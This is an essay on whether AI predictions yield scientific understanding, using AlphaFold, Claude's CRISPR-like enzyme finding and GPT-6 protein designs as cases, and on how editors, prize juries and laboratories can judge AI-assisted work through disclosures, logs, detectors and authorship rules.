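AI's faults may also be harder to average out. Psychologists have different bad habits, so a careful laboratory may contradict a careless one. But a popular research system that tends to take the first four datasets on a list will do so for everyone who uses it, so a hundred papers may share the mistake and seem to confirm one another. However, an AI system can store every analysis it runs, while people often forget the ones they abandoned. If developers keep complete logs and let reviewers read them, selective reporting may become easier to detect in AI papers than it has been in human ones.

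## Is a correct prediction enough for science?

A research team can report every test it ran and get every prediction right without knowing why its predictions come true. Correct predictions may be enough for someone who only needs to know what will happen, but scientists usually want explanations as well. Philosophers disagree about how much a system that only predicts can help to provide them.

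### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment could take years. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which the organisers compared predicted shapes with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was less than the width of an atom.

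AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. Suppose that in one species the 12th amino acid of a protein has a positive charge and the 80th a negative one, and that in a related species the charges are reversed. The two amino acids probably touch, since a change in one seems to have required a matching change in the other. Many such pairs narrow down the protein's shape, as a list of distances between towns narrows down where the towns can be on a map.

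Laboratories get a lot from predicted protein shapes. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how researchers looked for new relatives of Cas13, an enzyme that cuts RNA. Distantly related proteins can have similar shapes even when their sequences have little in common, so the researchers searched predicted shapes and found small Cas13 enzymes that still worked. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, points out that in many organisms 40 to 80% of genes code for proteins whose function is unknown.

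But AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein reaches its shape. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find it by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow some kind of route.

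In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the folding routes implied by AlphaFold 2 and seven other prediction programs with experimental evidence. The programs captured some information about how proteins fold, but their predictions about folding were less accurate than those of a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain. In the same year James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could rank candidate shapes accurately without any evolutionary data, and concluded that it had learned something about which shapes are stable. These findings could both be right, because a program can identify a protein's stable shape without correctly predicting the route by which the protein reaches it.

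### Trusting a reliable method

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a good reason to believe AlphaFold's predictions anyway. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), they discuss computer simulations that are *epistemically opaque*, meaning roughly that people can't inspect and follow all the steps that would justify the result. They argue that a researcher can still be justified in believing the result if the method usually gives true ones, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. People similarly trust their memory of breakfast without knowing how the brain stores memories.

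Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is testing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions. The third is the record of similar simulations, including the failures, and the fourth is the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek think much of this applies to other uses of computers. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann argues similarly that scientists can rely on AlphaFold because people they have reason to trust have tested it well.

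This seems right, but a method is reliable only for some range of cases. AlphaFold earned its reputation mostly on natural proteins, many of which have plenty of known evolutionary relatives. That record is much weaker evidence of how it will do on a protein in which a single amino acid has changed. AlphaFold often predicts nearly the same shape for the altered protein as for the original, even when the change stops the protein from folding properly. A biologist who knows that AlphaFold relies on evolutionary relatives can also guess that it will do worse on a protein that has few. So even someone who cares only about reliability can use some insight into how the method works.

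### Using a theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks science aims at understanding as well as prediction. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is consistent, fits the evidence and is intelligible to them. By "intelligible" he means that they have the skill to use the theory. One sign of this skill is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation.

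Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell what will happen if she heats a sealed can. The molecules will move faster and hit the sides harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A biologist cannot reason this way from AlphaFold's millions of numerical settings. She can run AlphaFold on a new protein sequence, but if she can guess the structure beforehand, she is using her knowledge of chemistry.

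On de Regt's account, a theory may be intelligible to some people but not others. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the evolutionary biologist David Krakauer, mentions a long-standing complaint that quantum mechanics lets people calculate without giving them conceptual understanding. De Regt could answer that many physicists do understand it, because they can tell without solving an equation that squeezing an electron into a smaller box raises its lowest possible energy. That answer would not satisfy critics who want a picture of what the electron is really doing.

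### The link between a model and the world

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that opacity is often blamed too much. In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models", she compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. The other's makers claimed it could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb.

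Doctors already have plenty of evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones, so the first network can help them understand which features of a mole matter. The second network used pictures from a dating site, and it might have succeeded by picking up on hairstyles, glasses or camera angles instead of the shape of the face. Nobody had shown that the patterns it used had anything to do with hormones. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. Reading every number in the network would not supply the missing evidence.

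AlphaFold has a strong link to the final shapes of proteins, because laboratories have measured so many of them, but a much weaker one to how proteins fold. But opacity and missing links can be related problems. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that people who don't understand a network are limited in what they can understand with it. They have a point, since anyone who could see that the second network was responding to glasses would know immediately that the theory about hormones had gained no support.

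### Illusions of understanding

A correct prediction may also make scientists think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett warn of three illusions. A biologist with an accurate predicted shape might believe she could explain it. A field might believe it was testing every promising idea when it was testing only those that suit AI tools. Researchers might also believe an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and people that shaped it. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Crockett adds that replacing people with diverse standpoints by AI tools would undo progress in bringing more perspectives into science.

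The first illusion also occurs without AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People gave lower ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked.

A later experiment suggests that AI can have a related effect. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. They scored about three points more than earlier test-takers who had worked without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. This is only indirect evidence for Messeri and Crockett's claim, because the participants were not doing science and they misjudged their scores rather than their ability to explain something.

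There is also evidence that AI narrows research. In a 2026 study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5% as AI spread. This fits the second warning, although AI may have attracted people to topics with a lot of data. The narrowing involves an *illusion* only if scientists believe they are still covering everything.

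A defender of prediction can also reply that scientists constantly rely on things they don't understand, such as a colleague's statistics or the electronics in a microscope. A biologist who admits that she doesn't know why AlphaFold works isn't mistaken about what she understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) partly supports this reply, since it holds that scientific understanding belongs to a community and not to any one person. But it warns that a community could accumulate impressive knowledge while gradually losing the ability to challenge it. Scientists can usually find someone who knows how a microscope works, but there may be nobody who can explain some AI results.

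### Tests of scientific understanding

If understanding is an ability, an examiner could test people and machines for it in the same way. In 2024, Kristian Barman, de Regt and colleagues proposed such a test in "Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines". Those tested would have to state facts, give explanations, and say what would happen if something were different.

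With sickle-cell disease, for example, the examiner could first ask which amino acid has changed in the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The answer is that valine has replaced glutamate. The examiner could then ask why this bends the red blood cells. Valine avoids water, so it creates a sticky patch where haemoglobin molecules join into long, stiff fibres. Finally, the examiner could ask what would happen if lysine had replaced glutamate. A student who understands the explanation can work out that lysine, which mixes well with water, would not make the same patch. Some people do have the lysine form of haemoglobin, and their cells don't sickle.

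The last question would test understanding better if its answer weren't in a textbook, where a language model could easily have read it. To rule out memory, an examiner would have to invent a case, as researchers did when they asked networks trained on orbits to predict forces.

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues suggest a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). They adapt de Regt's criterion to machines and add that a machine has gained understanding if it can transfer it to a human expert. In their test, a human or a machine teaches a student a theory, and a referee then questions teacher and student separately. The teacher passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations. They offer this transfer as a *sufficient* condition for understanding, so a machine that failed to teach anyone might still understand.

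Nobody seems to have published results from the full benchmark that Barman and colleagues proposed. The closest later evidence comes from the studies of orbits and of potemkin understanding, in which systems often failed to apply what they seemed to know. Newer models have since surpassed those systems.

### A CRISPR-like system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The discovery was neither a prediction nor an explanation. The enzyme belongs to a family that copies RNA into DNA, and next to its gene is a row of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

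*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how people asked the agents to look for new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

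Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the virus's repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reported in October that the genetic structure's function was still unknown.

How much people contributed is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to agents that had "only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude, and he suspects that the AI took his ideas. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific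 discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that Claude's finding matched his team's work. A match alone doesn't prove that Claude used that work, since two teams can find the same system independently.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the search show Claude noticing the repeats in the DNA itself. They also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how the agent spotted the pattern. But the transcripts begin after somebody had chosen this family of enzymes to search, so they can't show why that person chose it.

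None of this affects whether the repeats exist, and anyone can look for them in the viral DNA. For now, the discovery is valuable mainly because it gives biologists something to explain.

### Protein designs that had to bind

OpenAI's protein designs had a more definite purpose. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a laboratory can test a designed protein by making it and checking whether it attaches. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported tests by the company Onava. The table gives the results as listed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

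| Designs | Tested | Bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| Small new proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned pieces of five antibody medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two tasks started from antibodies that already bound their targets, which helps to explain their much higher success rates. The 11% success rate was harder to achieve, but GPT-6.2 didn't achieve it alone. It designed the shapes, and specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, though the two sets of targets only partly overlapped.

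A rate of 11% is still useful. If every design had that chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound. But success varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another. If the team had tested equal numbers of designs for each target, a laboratory testing 20 designs for the easiest target would almost certainly find one that bound, but one testing 20 for the hardest would have only about a 27% chance.

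The laboratory could test whether the protein bound without knowing how GPT-6.2 had arrived at its shape. According to らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI took what the models wrote while designing as a sign that they were using mathematics and several sciences. That is weak evidence of understanding, because written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, but the binding results would stand even if OpenAI's interpretation were wrong.

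### A therapy and a theory

Whether prediction is enough depends on what people want to do with it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Patients had no reason to wait for that explanation before taking it. If one of the 35 proteins became a safe and effective medicine, few people would refuse it because a language model had designed its shape. The protein would first have to pass many more tests, since, as oaoage points out, binding doesn't show that a protein is stable, safe or active in the body, or that it doesn't interfere with other proteins.

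But doctors learned things from research on how aspirin works that they could not have learned from a record of cured headaches. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that platelets use to help form clots, and platelets can't make more of the enzyme. A small daily dose is therefore enough to reduce clotting, although it would do little for a headache.

A theory has to help people decide what to try next, and a list of correct predictions may not do that. A researcher who wants to stop a protein from misfolding needs to know where the process goes wrong, and an accurate picture of the healthy shape doesn't show that. A company looking for a medicine needs only one of OpenAI's 35 successes to work, but a protein scientist would also want to know why the other 287 designs failed. If most of them had the same fault, she could correct it in the next batch instead of ordering another 322 designs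 without knowing what to change.

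## What should an evaluator ask to see?

A company that needs one protein to become a medicine and a scientist who wants to know why 287 designs failed would ask for different records of the same work. Editors, prize juries, funders and benchmark designers face similar choices, and every record they request takes up somebody's time. They can first ask what the judgment is for, whether anyone can check the product completely, and how much harm an unnoticed fault could do. The table gives rough answers for three evaluators.

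| | Short-story prize | Mathematics journal | Laboratory choosing drug candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reward a writer | To publish results that are correct, new and worth reading | To decide which molecules to develop |
| Complete check? | No | Only of correctness, and only with a formal proof | No, though it can test each molecule |
| Cost of a hidden fault | The wrong person wins | Others build on a false or borrowed result | Wasted years or harm to patients |

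Most prize juries mean to reward the writer as well as pick the best story, so they need to know who wrote the winner. The stories alone would be enough if the prize were only for the best story. A funder pays for work that nobody has done yet, and needs evidence that the applicant can do it. A benchmark designer wants the score to predict how a system will perform elsewhere, so she needs to know whether its developer trained it on her questions.

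### Disclosure statements

Writing a statement of what AI did takes an author a few minutes. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that mathematics journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed statements. The essay begins with such a statement, which names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), lists the tasks it helped with, such as finding legal precedents and putting together the bibliography, and says that a human did all the writing.

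In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) also wants authors to say which tasks AI tools performed. Guo would normally leave the product's name out of the published statement, to avoid advertising it, and keep technical details in a separate record when they are needed. Editors have a good reason to want that record for every paper, because it would let them find the papers that relied on a popular model if it turned out to have a systematic fault.

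An author can easily lie in such a statement. It is still useful, because an editor who discovers the lie can act on it without first showing that the result is wrong.

Honest authors may also be wrong about which ideas were theirs. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, warns that writers and scholars who insist their ideas are their own may not be able to tell. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy found a similar problem in 1989, when they had people take turns naming items in a category and then asked them to recall only their own answers. Some of the answers people claimed had come from others. A novelist who has discussed a plot with a chatbot for an hour could easily make the same mistake, so notes made at the time are better evidence than a statement written from memory.

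Being honest about AI use may also hurt authors. In 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI, and even less if someone else exposed them. But an author who is unlikely to get caught still has a reason to keep quiet. An editor could reduce this harm by collecting the disclosure statements but hiding them from reviewers until they have judged the text, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. That would also keep AI labels from affecting reviewers' opinions.

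Counting AI statements alone cannot show how common AI use is. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two areas of mathematics over five days in September, recording whether it had an AI statement, and writing to some authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. The share that used AI is presumably higher, since authors have more reason to hide AI use than to invent it.

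### Logs, drafts and records of origin

Logs and code are better evidence than statements because they can reveal what an author forgot or left out. In Luo and colleagues' study, giving an AI reviewer logs and code raised its accuracy at finding faults from 51% to 74%. Logs are cheap to store but can take a long time to read. At ten seconds each, a person would need about seven years of full-time work to read the almost five million messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so a reviewer would have to sample them or use another model.

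A researcher who controls the log can also delete the failures. One protection is to make the researcher announce the plan before starting. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before the first patient joined. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large trials funded by the US national heart institute reported a significant benefit on their main outcome before 2000, when registration began. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things had changed too, including the treatments, but some of the earlier researchers had probably chosen their main outcome after seeing the results.

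Drafts can show how a story developed, but a chatbot can write a clumsy first draft as easily as a polished one. A version history stored by an outside company is harder to fake because it shows when each sentence appeared, though the writer may still have been copying from another screen. Some cameras and programs attach a signed record of origin to a picture, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, so a missing record shows very little.

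Asking for drafts is also harder on some honest people than on others. A poet who composes in her head or throws away her notebooks has no drafts to show. A jury can make the request fairer by announcing before the competition opens that entrants should keep their drafts, and by accepting other evidence from people who work differently.

### Questions and unfamiliar tests

Evaluators can also interview authors to find out whether they understand their work, which is how Shah found some who didn't. But someone could prepare for an interview by studying a paper that AI had written. An editor might accept that, since anyone who had studied the paper well enough to answer every question could also correct its mistakes. A prize jury would still object, because someone can explain a story without having written it. Interviews also take time and can be unfair to people who are nervous or speaking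 a second language.

A system can answer questions about its work too, but its explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Giving it a new problem is usually more informative. Guo cites a comparison of two puzzle tests from 2026. Leading systems scored about 90–93% on ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged about 66%. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires interacting with an unfamiliar environment, they scored about 8–30 on a scale where the human baseline is 100.

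Guo's other example is Go, where programs that play far better than any human can still lose to weak opponents that exploit a particular flaw. In 2023 an amateur used such a flaw to beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games. The program's record against strong players would not have revealed the flaw, because strong players don't normally play that way.

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a test from June 2026 in which mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The researchers ran every query themselves instead of relying on the companies. Thirty mathematicians then spent two days marking the answers, which comes to six person-days per problem, not counting the time spent solving the problems.

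### AI-text detectors

An evaluator who has only the text can use a program to estimate whether AI wrote it. Early detectors were poor. The one OpenAI released in 2023 identified only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

Some detectors were also much less accurate for particular groups of people. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, though they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

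Commercial detectors of AI writing have improved a lot. In a 2025 study, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when another program had altered the AI text to sound more human. But someone willing to train a model can still avoid detection. The detector in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study missed nearly every passage by a model trained on a single author's books.

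Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize attracted 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Nobody knows how many came from AI, but suppose 5% did, or about 390. The table shows what would happen if the organisers screened every story with three different detectors. The first has the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 detector, and the other two are hypothetical.

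| AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | AI stories found | Honest writers accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9% | 101 | 667 | 13% |
| 90% | 1% | 351 | 74 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 351 | 7 | 98% |

The third detector looks good enough to use, but its error rate depends on the texts used to test it. If those were mostly American news articles and essays, the rate for Caribbean fiction might be quite different. A detector's verdict also doesn't come with an explanation that a writer could answer. At most, a jury could use it to decide where to look for better evidence.

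### A disputed story

The jury for that year's Commonwealth prize started looking for such evidence only after it had announced the winners. In May 2026 readers accused the Caribbean regional winner, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026) reports that the company's detector classed the story as entirely AI-generated. Accusers eventually named three of the five regional winners.

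The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Claude called the story "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This was weak evidence, because Claude can't look up what other people's chatbots have written, and nobody had shown that it was good at telling AI fiction from human fiction. Granta's Sigrid Rausing was more cautious, saying "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know."

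The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, used no AI tools in its review. Its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) explains that the foundation talked to all the regional winners about how they had written their stories, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories, and Nazir went on to win the overall prize. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) adds that at least seven people had read each winning story during the judging, though good readers can agree that a story is excellent without knowing who wrote it.

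The drafts and interviews were better evidence than a detector's score, though readers who haven't seen them have to trust the foundation. The review took about a month and came too late to prevent the damage. The writers faced public accusations during that time, and Somers (2026), in *Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That "AI Was Not Used"*, reports that Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

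Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, argues that such suspicions are culturally biased because people mistake features of postcolonial melodrama for signs of AI. Liang and colleagues' experiment makes this worry plausible, since the detectors they tested had trouble with one unfamiliar kind of English. But some of the criticism came from within the region. Global Voices reports that Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian who won the regional prize in 2015, was livid that the foundation stood by Nazir.

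A jury could avoid much of this by asking every shortlisted writer for drafts and a short conversation before announcing a winner. This is manageable with five or ten writers. Asking all of them also means nobody has to defend herself just because her style looked suspicious.

### What prize and copyright rules already require

Several prizes have rules about how a work is made. In 2023 the Recording Academy, which gives the Grammys, decided that only human creators are eligible. A song can include AI-generated material, but people must have made a meaningful contribution to whatever the category rewards. If a person writes a song and an AI voice sings it, the song could be eligible for a songwriting award but not a singing award.

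The organisers of the Oscars were more relaxed, saying in 2025 that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, but that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. This leaves each voter to decide how much the process matters, though they may know little about how the film was made.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association tried a similar approach for its Nebula Awards in December 2025. Under its first rule, writers would have disclosed any use of language models, and voters could have considered it. After members protested, the association excluded any work written even partly by a language model, and said it would disqualify works whose authors disclosed using one at any point in the writing. The second rule is clearer, but it punishes writers for answering truthfully, and the association may not be able to catch those who don't.

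Copyright law also treats identical works differently depending on how they were made. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that the law requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That ended the case, but the court could still consider the requirement in a future one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

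Because Thaler said the machine had made the picture on its own, the case did not settle how much a person has to contribute. The Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that copyright protects AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expression. This can happen when a person's own work is visible in the output, or when someone creatively arranges or modifies the output. Prompts alone are not enough. The report compares repeatedly revising a prompt to re-rolling dice because, as Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains, even a detailed prompt leaves the system to decide how to carry out the idea.

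The granddaughter who asked a chatbot for forty elegies got each draft by chance, so on the office's view she would not own the wording of the one she chose, although the line from her grandfather's letter would still count as human work. The woman who spent a month drawing a heron could register her drawing, but somebody who typed a prompt and got the same picture could not. The office can't tell the two apart by looking at the pictures, so it relies largely on applicants to disclose what AI contributed.

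The dice comparison is less convincing for someone who keeps revising a prompt to get a picture she already has in mind. Jason Allen says he used over 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an award at the Colorado State Fair. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* reports that the Copyright Office three times refused to register it. Allen sued, and in January 2026 the government asked the judge, in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), to rule in its favour without a trial.

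### Who is the author of a proof?

Most publishers don't accept an AI system as an author, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Disclosure rules vary more. ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model in papers for its 2026 conference, while Nature doesn't require them to disclose help with copy-editing.

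The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, but AI companies have their own authorship practices. The paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck, who works there, told Computational Complexity that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to be involved at the end. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

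Some mathematicians refused to sign that declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a supporter of it answers that keeping authorship human is a political position and can't be deduced from the concept of an author. This seems right. An author has traditionally both done the work and answered for it, and when AI does most of the work, a journal has to decide which of these it cares about. It could name Claude as the source of a proof and still require a person to answer questions and correct mistakes.

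Bjerre (2026) argues in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that answering for a text is the more important part of authorship. Denmark's culture minister had told an entrepreneur who used AI on his autobiography that he had not written the book. Bjerre objects that a larger role for the machine doesn't have to mean a smaller one for the human, and gives an example from medicine. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, a second opinion from AI raised the accuracy of their diagnoses from 75% to 82%, and the clinicians remained responsible for the diagnoses.

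When judging a paper as a human contribution, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools *could* reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Suppose a mathematician sees that a question about networks can be restated as one about polynomials, then spends six weeks proving a lemma that finishes the argument. If an ordinary AI tool can prove the lemma in an hour, she gets credit for seeing the connection but not for the lemma. A colleague who saw the same connection and let AI prove the lemma would get the same credit.

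An advantage of treating both papers the same way is that neither author gains by hiding AI use, and nobody has to guess from the prose who wrote what. Guo rejects AI detectors as a way to tell. Guo would also give a little credit for a clear account of failed routes, which might encourage authors to keep records that other mathematicians can learn from.

But the standard tools keep improving, so work that earned credit when a mathematician submitted it might earn none by the time a hiring committee reads it. The committee would have to judge the work against the tools available on a fixed date. It would also need a tool that hadn't seen the paper, since a model that has seen a proof can reproduce it without being able to find it. Choosing the right lemma may be most of the work, and the test leaves that part out if the reviewer gives the model the lemma. The method is also a poor way to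 judge students, because a doctoral student's first lemma may be easy for AI and still be good evidence of what she will be able to do in five years.

At a mathematics journal, these questions about credit can wait until the editor knows what the paper has established. If the paper comes with a formal proof, the editor can check the theorem by asking Buzzard's four questions, without seeing logs or drafts. Referees still need a readable account and a search for uncredited sources to decide whether the result is new and worth reading. But the editor shouldn't demand a formal proof from everyone, because producing one can require money and computing power that many mathematicians don't have.

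### Repeating a test on drug candidates

A laboratory choosing drug candidates has less reason to care who deserves credit and more reason to worry about errors. Unlike a prize jury, it can also repeat the test.

Suppose a company's AI system proposes 1,000 molecules, and the company tests whether each one binds to a protein. Five do, and the test detects all of them. It also wrongly passes 1% of the others, or about ten. The company sends the laboratory a list of the 15 molecules that passed, only a third of which bind. If the company doesn't mention the other 985, the list looks much better than it is.

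The laboratory could test the 15 again instead of asking for the full record. If the errors are random, each of the ten false successes has a 1% chance of passing a second time, so probably none will. These 15 tests would give the laboratory most of the benefit of a complete log without requiring it to trust the company.

The errors may not be random, though. Some molecules will pass the test every time because they clump together or interfere with its chemicals, so the second test should measure binding differently. The laboratory also has reason to ask which molecules failed and what they had in common, because it would otherwise have to pay to find that out again.

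The laboratory should also keep dated records of its staff's ideas. In another case brought by Thaler, a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be named as an inventor on a patent, so the laboratory may one day have to show what its scientists contributed to a molecule.

Repeating a test on 15 molecules gives little evidence about whether any of them is safe. Safety has to be tested in animals and humans, however the molecule was discovered. This may be why the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 excludes AI used to discover drugs. The guidance covers AI that helps produce evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness, and calls for more evidence about a model when more depends on its output.

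One example in the guidance is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model identifies which patients are at low enough risk to go home after taking it instead of staying in hospital for observation. If the model is wrong about a patient who is sent home, there may be no later check to catch the mistake. The agency therefore wants to know what data the developer trained the model on and how well it performed on patients who weren't in that data.
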